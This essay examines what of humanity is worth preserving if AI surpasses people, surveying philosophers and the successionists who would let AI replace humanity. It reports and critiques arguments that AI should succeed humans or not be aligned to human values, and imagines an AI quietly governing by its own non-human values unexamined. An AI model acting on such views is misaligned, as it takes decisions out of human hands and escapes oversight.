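# What AI asks about humanity's future: what to preserve, and what people are for once surpassed

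## The questions, and the terms needed to discuss them

Most research on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence is about the technical problem of building systems that are more capable than people but still do what people want. A smaller literature, much of it by philosophers, is about what people should want if that problem is solved. Its questions include how much of humanity as it is now people should try to keep, and what they would do with themselves once machines did everything better.

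Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI company Google DeepMind, raised these questions in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). Most of the post proposes that the United States set up a standards body, paid for mainly by industry, to which the leading laboratories would submit new models for testing up to 30 days before release. "Even if we solve these hard technical challenges", he writes near the end, questions will remain about how to run an economy without scarcity, what values to live by, what meaning and purpose will be, and how the human condition might change. He does not want technologists to answer them alone.

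In January, on a panel at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, he had suggested that sharing out the new wealth might be easier than working out what happens to "the human condition and humanity as a whole". He was still fairly cheerful, because people already put effort into art and extreme sports without much economic reason to.

The subject can be split into three questions: what of humanity people should try to preserve, what purpose people would have once AI surpassed them, and whether either question deserves priority over the technical work. An answer to one settles surprisingly little about the others. Someone might think that nothing about humanity needs preserving, which would make the purpose of future people moot. Someone else might insist that humanity continue at all costs without knowing what purpose its members would have. A third person might find both questions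 momentous and still want them to wait, because nobody will have any purpose if the technical work fails badly enough.

The two chief executives on the Davos stage leaned toward different priorities. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought people should put "almost all of our effort" into getting through the dangerous period ahead, and the dangers he listed included uncontrolled AI, bioterrorism and lost jobs. Hassabis thought that even five or ten years was not long to prepare for what follows. Stephen Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for DeepMind's own institute, similarly argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people who expect AI to transform society have to decide which transformations they want. These priorities may conflict less than they seem to, because Hassabis's complaint at Davos was that too few economists were thinking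 about the aftermath, and economists who took up the subject would not usually be leaving jobs in AI safety.

### The working assumption

The first two questions are easiest to see if we assume that AI surpasses people and obeys them. This assumes both superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task, and success at alignment, which is making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) assumes much the same and calls the result a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical end needs human effort.

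Hassabis's own term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), sets a lower bar, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at DeepMind the same month, doubted that AGI was well defined and preferred to think of a continuum. This disagreement makes little difference to the questions. If Cowen is right, they still arise, but gradually, one field at a time, as people lose their lead.

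The assumption may well turn out false, since nobody has shown how to align a superintelligence. It is useful because it rules out the reply that a good enough machine would take care of everything. An obedient AI would be very good at achieving goals, but people would have to choose them. They could ask the AI for advice, which might be excellent, but they would still have to decide whether to act on it, whose objections should count, and how much of the decision to hand over. The assumption also leaves open whom the AI obeys, which matters because people want very different things.

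AI's obedience doesn't make people useful again either. If AI can do every task better, doing one by hand may be a good choice, but nobody needs a person to do it.

Part of the assumption already holds. By December 2026 AI systems had solved mathematics problems that had defeated people for generations, and they were writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. In January Amodei had described engineers at Anthropic who no longer wrote code themselves, and he guessed that models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. At Davos, Hassabis said he expected automation to come first in code and mathematics partly because answers there can be checked quickly, whereas checking a prediction about a chemical compound may require a slow experiment. He also thought it much harder for a machine to come up with a good question than to answer one. *Is there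 a philosopher in the house?* (Boles, 2026) reports that Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback programme at Anthropic, described another gap at a Harvard panel in September. A person carries a lifetime of experience into each moment, whereas a language model starts afresh with each new stretch of text. AI now outperforms the best people at some intellectual tasks but not at practically all of them, so no known system is a superintelligence.

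### What "preserving humanity" can mean

Cowen opened his talk with the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about when a ship stops being the same ship if its owners replace its planks one at a time. He used it to introduce the question of life's meaning in a world with very powerful AI. The puzzle applies at least as well to preservation, where people also disagree about what the thing being preserved is.

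"Preserving humanity" can mean keeping human beings in existence. It can mean keeping human traits and ways of life, such as childhood, marriage, grief, cooking and religion. Or it can mean making sure that what happens on a large scale continues to depend on human values.

To see that these differ, imagine the year 2300. Ten billion people live on Earth, healthy and contented. They fall in love, raise children, celebrate their festivals and follow football. Several generations ago, their ancestors asked an AI to run public affairs by its own best judgement, and it still does. Over time, that judgement has come to rest on values that no human holds. Suppose the AI values variety among crystals and is converting Mercury into as many kinds as physics allows. It also looks after people very well, and nobody objects to what it is doing, mainly because nobody has examined it.

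In this future, human beings survive and their ways of life largely do too, but human values do not govern it. Someone who cared only about the survival of the species and its customs would be satisfied, while anyone who cared about those values would think almost everything had been lost, because Earth is a very small part of the resources available. It is arguable whether the AI obeyed, since it did what the ancestors asked but surely not what they would have wished. Engineers who had checked only that the system followed instructions could miss this kind of failure.

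Other combinations are possible. Humans might choose not to have children and die out, leaving the world to digital minds (minds running on computers, whether designed as AI or copied from human brains) that govern it with the kindness and fairness their makers cared about. Or humans might keep both their numbers and their authority, but use that authority to eliminate childhood, ageing and grief, until someone from 2026 would recognise little about them except their anatomy.

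Even "human survival" could mean either that nobody now alive dies prematurely or that humans continue to exist after everyone now alive has died. A slow, voluntary extinction through falling birth rates would prevent only the second.

The distinctions matter because people often defend one kind of preservation with arguments for another. For example, the claim that AI should not kill anyone is about preserving beings. It does not support keeping marriage or mortality as they are, or show that humans should stay in control forever.

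### Value, welfare and moral status

Something may be worth preserving because it has instrumental value, meaning it is good only as a means to something else, or because it has final value, meaning it is good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates the difference with the example of helping people in need. Helping them is good because it satisfies their needs, and satisfying their needs is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. We can then ask what is good about pleasure, and sooner or later we reach something that "just is" good. That last thing has final value, and the earlier things in the chain are good because they lead to it.

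Philosophers disagree about what belongs at the end of the chain. Hedonists admit only pleasure and, on the bad side, pain, but most others include more. The same entry gives one of the most comprehensive lists, by William Frankena, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure, esteem, and "power and experiences of achievement". If there were a superintelligence, beauty and friendship look fairly safe, but power does not. Achievement is harder to judge, and Frankena's wording complicates the question, because an AI could give anybody who asked the *experience* of achievement without any actual achievement.

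Much of the dispute about purpose depends on the distinction between instrumental and final value. A doctor's work has instrumental value because it cures patients, and her exercise of a difficult skill may also have final value, meaning that it is good for its own sake. Once AI cures patients better and more cheaply, her work loses almost all its instrumental value. Any final value remains, unless it depended on patients needing her.

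Many writers say "intrinsic" where they mean "final". In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) define a thing's intrinsic value as value that depends only on its internal properties, and its final value as the value it has as an end. The distinction traditionally made no difference, because philosophers took valuing a thing for its own sake to mean valuing it for what it is like in itself. Christine Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill have argued that some final values are not intrinsic. Many people would be sorrier to lose a poem in the poet's own handwriting than a perfect facsimile of it. If that preference is justified, a flawless digital reconstruction of human life might leave out something that mattered.

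Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A villain's good health is good for the villain, even if one thinks it makes the world worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, there are three standard kinds of theories of welfare. Hedonist theories judge welfare by pleasure and pain, and desire theories by whether people get what they want. Objective-list theories judge it by whether a life contains certain goods, such as friendship or knowledge, regardless of how the person feels about them. The people of 2300 do very well by the hedonist measure. They also do well on a desire theory, provided none of them wants a say in what happens to Mercury. An objective-list theorist would have to decide whether self-government belongs on the list.

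A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others owe it certain treatment. A dog has moral status but a cathedral does not. Burning down a cathedral may be terrible, but it wrongs the people who cared about the building, not the building itself. Whether digital minds could have moral status is disputed. The answer matters greatly if they inherit the world, because that future would contain either a great many beings with moral status or none.

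### Purpose, meaning and happiness

People who worry that AI will leave them with "nothing to live for" could fear losing purpose, meaning or happiness. A purpose is an end that one's efforts serve, meaning is what makes a life significant, and happiness is a feeling of enjoyment and contentment. Ordinary speech doesn't clearly distinguish purpose from meaning, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* lists purpose as one of three things people have in mind when they talk about meaning, along with significance and making sense. But a person can have a purpose that is not worth having, so it is useful to distinguish the two.

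Happiness is the easiest of the three to distinguish from the others. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give its user any experiences the user wanted. A life inside it could be very happy, yet very few people regard such a life as a candidate for meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) notes. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the more ordinary example of a life spent on the couch watching sitcom re-runs. If the viewer enjoyed every minute, that life would be happy but have no purpose and, on most views, no meaning.

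Sisyphus has the opposite problem. The gods of Greek myth condemned him to roll a stone up a hill for eternity, which gives him a very clear purpose but little else. Philosophers' examples of meaning without much happiness include Van Gogh, whose paintings won their reputation after his death, and the stereotypical image of Mother Teresa as someone who gave up her own good for the sake of others.

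Most philosophers who write on the subject treat meaning as a final value that comes in degrees, so one person's life can have more meaning than another's. As the Stanford entry points out, one can still hold that people with relatively meaningless lives have equal moral standing, and even that others ought to help them. Likewise, if AI makes human lives in general somewhat less meaningful, people would lose something of value but keep their full claim to decent treatment.

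Meaning *in* life, which a particular person's life can have, also differs from the meaning *of* life, which concerns the human species as a whole. Philosophers have lately written mostly about the first. AI could disturb both. A translator whose skill no longer matters to anyone has suffered a loss in her own life. The Harvard panel discussed something closer to the second, which Boles describes as the question of humanity's place when people are "no longer solely at the center of things". The panel belongs to a series on what its organisers call a "Copernican moment", after the astronomer who moved the Earth from the middle of the universe. The comparison fits the species better than the translator, because Copernicus's theory changed humanity's place in the universe but took away few people's work.

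Meaning without purpose is the hardest combination to illustrate, because nearly all the stock examples of significant lives are of people who got something done. The best candidates probably come from love and friendship, which philosophers commonly count as sources of meaning along with discovery and creative work. A grandfather whose family adores him need not be working towards anything. If his life has meaning simply because of what he and his family are to one another, then people could lose every useful purpose and keep much of what makes their lives significant. But he may matter to them because he is still useful in some quiet way, in which case people who lost their purpose would lose much more of that significance.

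## The case for preserving humanity for its own sake

Few people need an argument that AI should not kill anyone. It is harder to say what would be wrong if humanity died out peacefully. Suppose people slowly stopped having children, perhaps because they preferred the company of AI. They lived long, comfortable lives and left the world to machines wiser and happier than they had ever been. Nobody died early or was forced into anything. Would it matter that there were no more humans?

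In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. Contractualists hold, roughly, that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably object to any principle that allowed it. People who will never exist cannot object, and neither can a civilisation. On this view, an extinction that physically harmed nobody would be wrong only if it distressed the people who lived through it.

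*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes "equivalence views", which hold that extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about, from "further-loss views", which hold that the absence of humans is an additional loss. The most familiar further loss is the happy lives that would never be lived. Theories that compare populations address this loss, which gives humans no special claim if machines can be happy too. Samuel Scheffler, G. A. Cohen, Johann Frick and Bernard Williams offer reasons that might favour humanity in particular, although none of them was writing mainly about AI.

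### What the living get from the unborn

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. By "the afterlife" he means other people's lives continuing after one's own death. He expects that most of us would be dismayed, and that many of our projects would stop seeming worthwhile. Cancer research is his clearest example, because a cure may be decades away and even an immediate one would not help people for long. He thinks much the same about having children, and about a lot of political activism and building.

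The asteroid would also kill the people we love, which might explain the dismay by itself. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Nobody in this scenario has to die early, yet James describes a world of apathy, in which people lose interest even in sex. Scheffler does not insist on these details, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to engage in them, and care less about them. He allows that relief from severe pain would still matter, and that friendship probably would. Things that matter only within a game, such as a hotel in Monopoly, would matter as much as before.

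He concludes from this that, in some respects, the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival does. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and we don't treat that as a catastrophe. But we would regard it as a catastrophe if no more people were going to be born.

One could object that this is just self-interest, because the youngest people in an infertile world would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler replies by supplying them with thoughtfully programmed caregiver robots. If self-interest were the whole story, the robots should allow people to face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths, and he finds this incredible. (He had thought of the robots as science fiction until he came across news reports about real ones.)

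These robots are servants, so the example doesn't show whether artificial *successors* would be good enough. In a footnote, Scheffler considers a closer case, in which a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly appears just as humans are about to disappear. He thinks they might be some consolation, but not as good as the survival of our own species, partly because they would probably not give us a "personalized relation to the future", which is roughly the sense that we would be socially at home there if we could somehow come back. But he adds that a lot would depend on what they were like and how their history related to ours.

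This qualification matters for AI. Unlike a species that sprang up overnight, digital minds that people had built, taught from human books and lived alongside for a century might not be strangers to us. Someone alive today might feel more at home among them than among the humans of the year 12000. Scheffler's argument is therefore a good reason not to leave the world empty, but a weaker reason to prefer distant human descendants to familiar artificial ones.

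Susan Wolf is one of several critics of the conjecture. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she accepted that the news would be unsettling at first but thought that people should "snap out of it", because they could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help one another. That is a claim about how people ought to react, while the conjecture is about how they would. Scheffler acknowledges this gap, and says the conjecture directly supports only the claim that our valuing things depends on our confidence that humanity will outlive us. To show that we also take their actual value to depend on humanity's survival, he imagines a drug that would give people in a doomed world a false belief that humanity would continue. He thinks most of us would not expect the drug to make our projects worthwhile again. That is plausible, but it only shows what we believe about value, and Scheffler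 concedes that we could be wrong.

Mark Johnston objected in a Boston Review review that a precondition of valuing things need not matter more than the things we value. Without the Big Bang, for example, nothing would matter to anyone either. Scheffler had anticipated a version of this objection involving oxygen. He answered that we care about humanity's future in its own right, and that its disappearance would strike us as a *reason* to care less about other things, whereas a lack of oxygen would stop us from caring only by killing us.

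Johnston's complaint is harder to answer. He says Scheffler's comparison describes the end of humanity vividly but treats the deaths of everybody we love as a distant fact. In a fairer test, the people you love are in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can save them, but if you do, humanity will end after they have died naturally. It is far from obvious that most people would choose humanity. Johnston then adjusts the case so that numbers alone do not decide it, and admits that he does not know what he would do.

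Johnston also thinks the value of our lives cannot depend very deeply on humanity's future. If our lives need a human future to be worthwhile, then presumably that future must itself contain worthwhile lives, since Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy would be little comfort. But humanity will end some day. On this view, the last generation's lives will not be worthwhile because they will have no successors, so their parents' lives will not be worthwhile either, and so on back to the beginning, as in a Ponzi scheme that has run out of investors. Johnston concludes that much of what is good in life, such as conversation, food, music and bringing up children, needs nothing later to make it worthwhile. Scheffler's official claim avoids the regress, because he asks only that humanity last a good while after us. But then it is unclear why having successors should make our lives worthwhile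 if their own lives are empty.

Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, argues that Scheffler misunderstands why we are calm about death. People accept their own mortality because they have always known about it and have chosen projects that others can carry on. A proper comparison would be with immortals who suddenly learned that they would die, and their projects would probably collapse too. Altshuler thinks we care about future people because they let us partly survive our own deaths, and adds that we should care about more than the *human* afterlife. If he is right, a successor that remembered us might provide much of what we wanted from our descendants.

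If the conjecture is true, ending humanity would demoralise living people, and Finneron-Burns's contractualist can count that as a harm to them. But any duty based on this harm would depend on how people feel. It would lapse if a generation grew up content to be the last, although Scheffler doubts that any generation would be. It also may not extend very far into the future because, as Johnston notes, each of us might need humanity to last only a few generations after our deaths.

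### Keeping what something better could replace

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He does not mean conservatism in the party-political sense, and was himself a Marxist. He describes two ways of valuing a thing beyond caring how much value it contains. *Particular* valuing is valuing it as the particular valuable thing it is. *Personal* valuing is valuing it because of its special relation to oneself, as someone might value the kitchen table where her children did their homework. He also considers, more briefly, the idea that we must accept some things as given.

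Cohen, quoted in Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), argues for particular valuing with the example of a sculptor who destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one and feels no regret. In Cohen's view, the sculptor has treated the old statue as a mere vessel for beauty. If the statue was valuable for its own sake, destroying it was a loss that the better one did not cancel.

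The same reasoning seems to apply to a species. Even if digital minds were wiser and happier than humans, anyone who gladly replaced humans with them would be treating humans as containers for wisdom and happiness. But particular and personal valuing give reasons to different parties. If humanity merits particular valuing, everyone has a reason to preserve it, including an AI with no ties to us. Personal valuing gives a reason only to those with the right relation to humanity, which at present means us.

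Neither reason is absolute. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen asking readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour this truth when it conflicts with others. So Cohen's view gives us a reason to turn down a successor slightly better than humanity, but doesn't settle whether to turn down one a thousand times better.

Nebel raises several problems for Cohen's principle. A sandcastle may have value for its own sake, but we have no reason to make it last forever. A pleasant sensation is valuable too, but nobody should keep it when a better one is available. Nebel also imagines that we have a fake second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, which has some value of its own, and could swap it for the lost original. Surely we should, yet the principle implies that we should protect the fake because it is the one that exists. The principle is also awkward when applied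 to AI succession, because once digital minds had replaced humanity, it would give a reason to protect them and no reason to bring humans back.

Nebel contrasts Cohen's view with Scheffler's, on which we have reason to preserve valuable things that we actually value. This helps with the sandcastle, because part of what we value about it is that it will not last, but it makes the reason depend on our attitudes again. Nebel instead proposes confining the conservative reason to valuable entities for whom things can be good or bad, and basing it on concern for their good. That clearly protects the people who now exist, but less clearly the human species, which may have no good apart from that of its members.

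Some philosophers doubt that Cohen's examples call for a special principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who wants the best outcome can explain many of them by counting historical significance as a source of value. *Conservatism Reconsidered* argues that Cohen's own cases do not favour his thesis over ordinary theories of value, although it offers a different case that might. If history is what matters, humanity's long past gives it an advantage, but a good enough successor could still outweigh that.

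### Humanity as valuable in itself

Humanity lasts only because new members keep replacing old ones, so it is not obvious what a conservative about humanity would be conserving. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, suggests that it is humanity itself, which he thinks has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He contrasts this with the claim that we should keep humanity going to maximise the number of happy lives. In his view, humanity is special because of its capacities, which include complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history.

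The two approaches differ on whether it is better to have more people. If the goal is to have more happy people, many trillions living at once, just before extinction, would be as good as the same number spread over a million years. Frick thinks we have a reason to prolong humanity that is not also a reason to enlarge it. We can cherish, protect and respect a valuable thing without wanting more instances of it. So we might honour humanity's value as well with a stable population of one billion as with a hundred billion, and nobody would have a duty to fill the galaxy with people.

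In a later paper, *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns objects that Frick's argument shifts between individual humans and humanity as a whole. We can respect the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes. If the value lies in individual humans, and respecting it likewise doesn't require creating more of them, then we could respect every human and still let the species die out, because humans die. Frick told her that he did not intend this conclusion. She thinks humanity is less like the Sphinx than like a forest, which survives only if new trees keep replacing the old.

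The forest analogy may help Frick. A forester has to plant enough trees for the forest to remain a forest, but doesn't have to make it bigger. Likewise, humanity's value could give us a reason to have children without giving us a reason to have as many as possible. As Finneron-Burns says, how many people are enough remains vague. But Frick adds that we have reason to keep humanity flourishing, not merely to see that it "grimly soldiers on".

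A more serious difficulty is that sufficiently advanced digital minds might have every capacity on Frick's list. Their civilisation would then have final value for the same reasons that ours does. Frick would need something like Cohen's bias towards what already exists to conclude that ours should not be replaced by theirs. The two views fit together quite naturally, and Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups them as views on which humanity is an appropriate object of conservative valuing. But anyone who combines them must answer the objections to both.

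The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the human species are partial, because they come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will probably come to favour an earlier end, so our descendants may have to choose between the two kinds of reason.

### Taking humanity's side

In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams (2006) openly relies on reasons that are partial to humans. He argues that we can favour humans because they matter more to us, without thinking that they matter more to the universe. He holds that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant.

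The obvious objection is that a racist could say the same about his race. Critics such as Peter Singer call the preference for humans "speciesism", a charge that Larry Page reportedly made against Elon Musk when the two quarrelled about AI. Singer would judge each individual by traits such as self-awareness and rationality, rather than by whether it is human. Williams asks why those traits should count and being human should not. If they count because we care about them, then being human should count too, since we also care about human beings. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument again depends on the cosmic point of view.

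He also argues that the comparison with racism is inaccurate. When racists had to justify themselves, they rarely cited race alone. They also made false claims about intelligence or character, whereas people who rescue strangers from a burning building because they are human do not seem to need any further claim. With other animals, the only question is how we should treat them, because they cannot ask us for a justification, but anyone who thinks about women or other races in that way is already prejudiced.

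An AI that could argue would plainly undermine this last point. Williams saw the problem and explored it by imagining the arrival of benevolent, reasonable aliens who are better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much "species-self-assertion" is destabilising, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, while others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, or identity with it, which Williams compares to the loyalty of Basque separatists. He thinks we already have this ethical concept but rarely need to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth could appeal to a loyalty of its own.

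Williams then makes the aliens' plans worse by supposing that they conclude, fairly and with great knowledge of our history, that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. He does not say that the collaborators would have to agree, but he does not see how they could be sure their reluctance was more than another self-serving prejudice. At that point, he thinks, the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

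This is a powerful argument against anybody who thinks that an impartial case for replacing humanity would settle the matter, but it does less to show that the resisters are right. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against several objections from Julian Savulescu, who thinks Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and ignores the arbitrariness of species membership. Savulescu also objects that Williams relies on internalism, a disputable theory that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. If internalism is false, the resisters might have a reason to give way whatever they feel. The objection about arbitrariness is easier to answer, because being someone's daughter is also an accident of birth, and few people conclude that a daughter should be indifferent to her parents.

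The AI researcher Nina Panickssery objects to AI taking humanity's place because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a theory of value that requires biological humans. But she would not sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She says it would be odd to insist that others should prefer her family, but she expects people to agree that they should be free to prefer their own, and that their species should continue.

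One critic replied that he also had a hardwired urge to hurt his opponents, and worked hard to suppress it. Someone else answered that such urges undermine our other aims, whereas we can keep some preferences without sacrificing anything. Whether a preference for humans requires a sacrifice depends on how people act on it. Excluding sentient AI from the world might sacrifice a lot of happiness and variety, but humans could insist on surviving and still share the world with AI.

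Nobody has a relationship with eight billion people, so loyalty to the species cannot rest on quite the same basis as loyalty to a family. Its size and anonymity make it more like loyalty to a race. But racism is wrong mainly because of what racists do to outsiders, and family loyalty also has limits on how outsiders may be treated. A father may rescue his own daughter first, but he may not steal another child's medicine for her. By that standard, humans may decline to be replaced, but they may not mistreat digital minds that have moral status. This still leaves little to say to a person who feels no loyalty to humanity, except that most people do feel it and the future is theirs too.

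### Which descendants count as humanity

Anyone who wants to preserve humanity has to say what humanity is. Finneron-Burns tests the simplest answer, that humanity is all the living members of *Homo sapiens*, against two cases. In one, a catastrophe leaves a man and a woman who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In the other, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. The species survives in both cases, but she thinks humanity does not. Frick describes a similar case in which each generation starts from scratch, without knowing that earlier ones existed, and he thinks much of what we mean by humanity would be lost.

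Perhaps, then, humanity consists of the reasoning, the culture and the flourishing. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, would include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. On these definitions, uploaded humans would count, AI might, and the gentle ending would not be an extinction.

Finneron-Burns disagrees. She thinks humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it would end if uploads or AI replaced everyone, however well they did. To explain why bodies matter, she borrows Williams's idea that it matters *to us* that our own species is the one that reasons, creates culture and flourishes, because we feel kinship with our own kind. But kinship is a weak reason for excluding uploads. A faithful upload of your sister would remember your childhood,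 and if you believed that she was conscious, you would probably feel closer to her than to a stranger with a body.

Biological change raises the same problem more slowly. Finneron-Burns notes that *Homo sapiens* might evolve into another species, and presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not consider this particularly bad. Panickssery can also accept very gradual improvement, provided each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. She contrasts our evolution from apes with an imaginary history in which chimps raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and took over. She thinks she might even agree to edit herself, gene by gene, into her remote descendant if she could reflect on each step. She might also accept uploading if the copies were faithful and lived equally real lives. But every generation along the way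 would have to live, because she values her children independently of any grandchildren they might have.

A weakness of this test is that a long enough series of welcome steps could end somewhere the first generation would have hated. The test also implies that, of two identical populations of digital minds, one could be our descendants and the other our replacements. Families already work this way, since being someone's grandchild depends on more than resemblance, though it would be a strange result in biology.

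## The case for letting AI succeed humanity

The roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, says he is less alarmed than many people because he regards future machines as our "mind children" and as "ourselves in more potent form". Most parents expect their children to outlive them and hope they will do better. If machines are our children, a world that belonged to them might count as a success for humanity.

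Critics and reporters use the term "successionism" for the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which our species dies out, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Successionists object only to final extinction. Torres, who opposes them, thinks they mislead people when they say they are against human extinction.

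### Page, Sutton and Faggella

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is probably the most powerful person said to hold this view. According to Torres, Page believes that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that things will almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Elon Musk gave a harsher version in April 2026, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. In testimony quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk traced OpenAI's whole story to that insult.

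These are different positions. Someone who expects free digital minds to behave well may also expect humans to do well alongside them, whereas Page, as Musk describes him, would not mind if humans didn't. It is hard to know which position Page holds, because both accounts come from his critics, and Musk was trying to persuade a jury that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people should try stepping aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe". From there he sees four great stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, so people can have intelligent children without knowing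 what intelligence is. In his view, if people understood an intelligence well enough to design it, they could change it much faster, and it could design others. Sutton thinks we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also suggested that some AI systems might be more like citizens than tools, and that treating powerful ones as slaves would be unethical.

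Today's language models don't fit Sutton's picture of design very well, because engineers design the training and then have to study the result to find out how it works. Patel raised a different problem, that kinship with our successors is little reason to hand over power to them. Whether we should depends on what they would be like. The Nazis were human, but nobody who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would feel comfortable handing over power to them.

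Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, defines a "worthy successor" as an AI so capable and morally valuable that you would "gladly prefer" it to humanity to run the government and decide the future of life. In another passage that Torres quotes, he says the successor should have more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and moral value than all of humanity. He thinks that creating such a being should ultimately be the only moral aim of artificial general intelligence. Moral value has to matter most, since a clever, durable and worthless machine would be a calamity by his own standards. The definition also concerns who is in charge, so humans could live on under a worthy successor, although Faggella is plainly not interested in keeping them as they are.

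In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella called him brave and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

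In his own talk, Faggella compared consciousness, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, to a flame, and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that humans cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Over drinks afterwards, the guests disagreed about how much of humanity should survive. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then to control its own evolution, and he expected only a select group of humans to survive. A researcher from a major AI company was content for no humans to survive, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

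Samuel says this is not a fringe view, and Torres says it is close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley. Faggella's invited guests are weak evidence that the view is common, and his remark to Carson suggests he thought they were unusual. But the views of a few people who build the most capable AI systems may matter more than those of many people who don't.

### The argument from better minds

Successionists put their case in various ways, but the strongest version is short:

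1. What makes a future valuable is the qualities of the minds in it, not their species.
2. AI could have those qualities to a greater degree than humans do.
3. So a future of such minds could be better than a human one.

The claim about species is attractive. If we met kind and thoughtful aliens, very few of us would call their friendships worthless because of their species. But the premise also requires that humanity's history and our loyalty to our own kind add nothing to the value of a human future. A cautious successionist could concede that they add something but argue that sufficiently better minds would outweigh it.

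Samuel, like Williams, rejects the cosmic vantage point, arguing that things are valuable to someone, and "we're valuable to us". That is a fair reply to Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe. It works less well against the premise itself, because a happy digital mind would also be someone, and its life would presumably be valuable to it.

Whether AI could have more of the right qualities depends on which qualities those are. If they include happiness or love, AI must be able to have experiences. Somebody must also be able to build minds with these qualities rather than others. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* assumes that we will be able to create artificial creatures "with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose". He argues that, given that power, we should "engineer our extinction" so that creatures with better lives can have the planet's resources.

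This is a very large assumption. Much of alignment research aims to learn how to choose a mind's traits reliably, so a successionist who wants good successors needs that research to succeed. Yet some of the successionists Samuel describes think it is wrong to align AI with human values, because AI might become morally better than we are. It might, but nothing in the argument shows that greater intelligence brings greater kindness. Without a way to make or recognise a kind successor, people could only hope for one.

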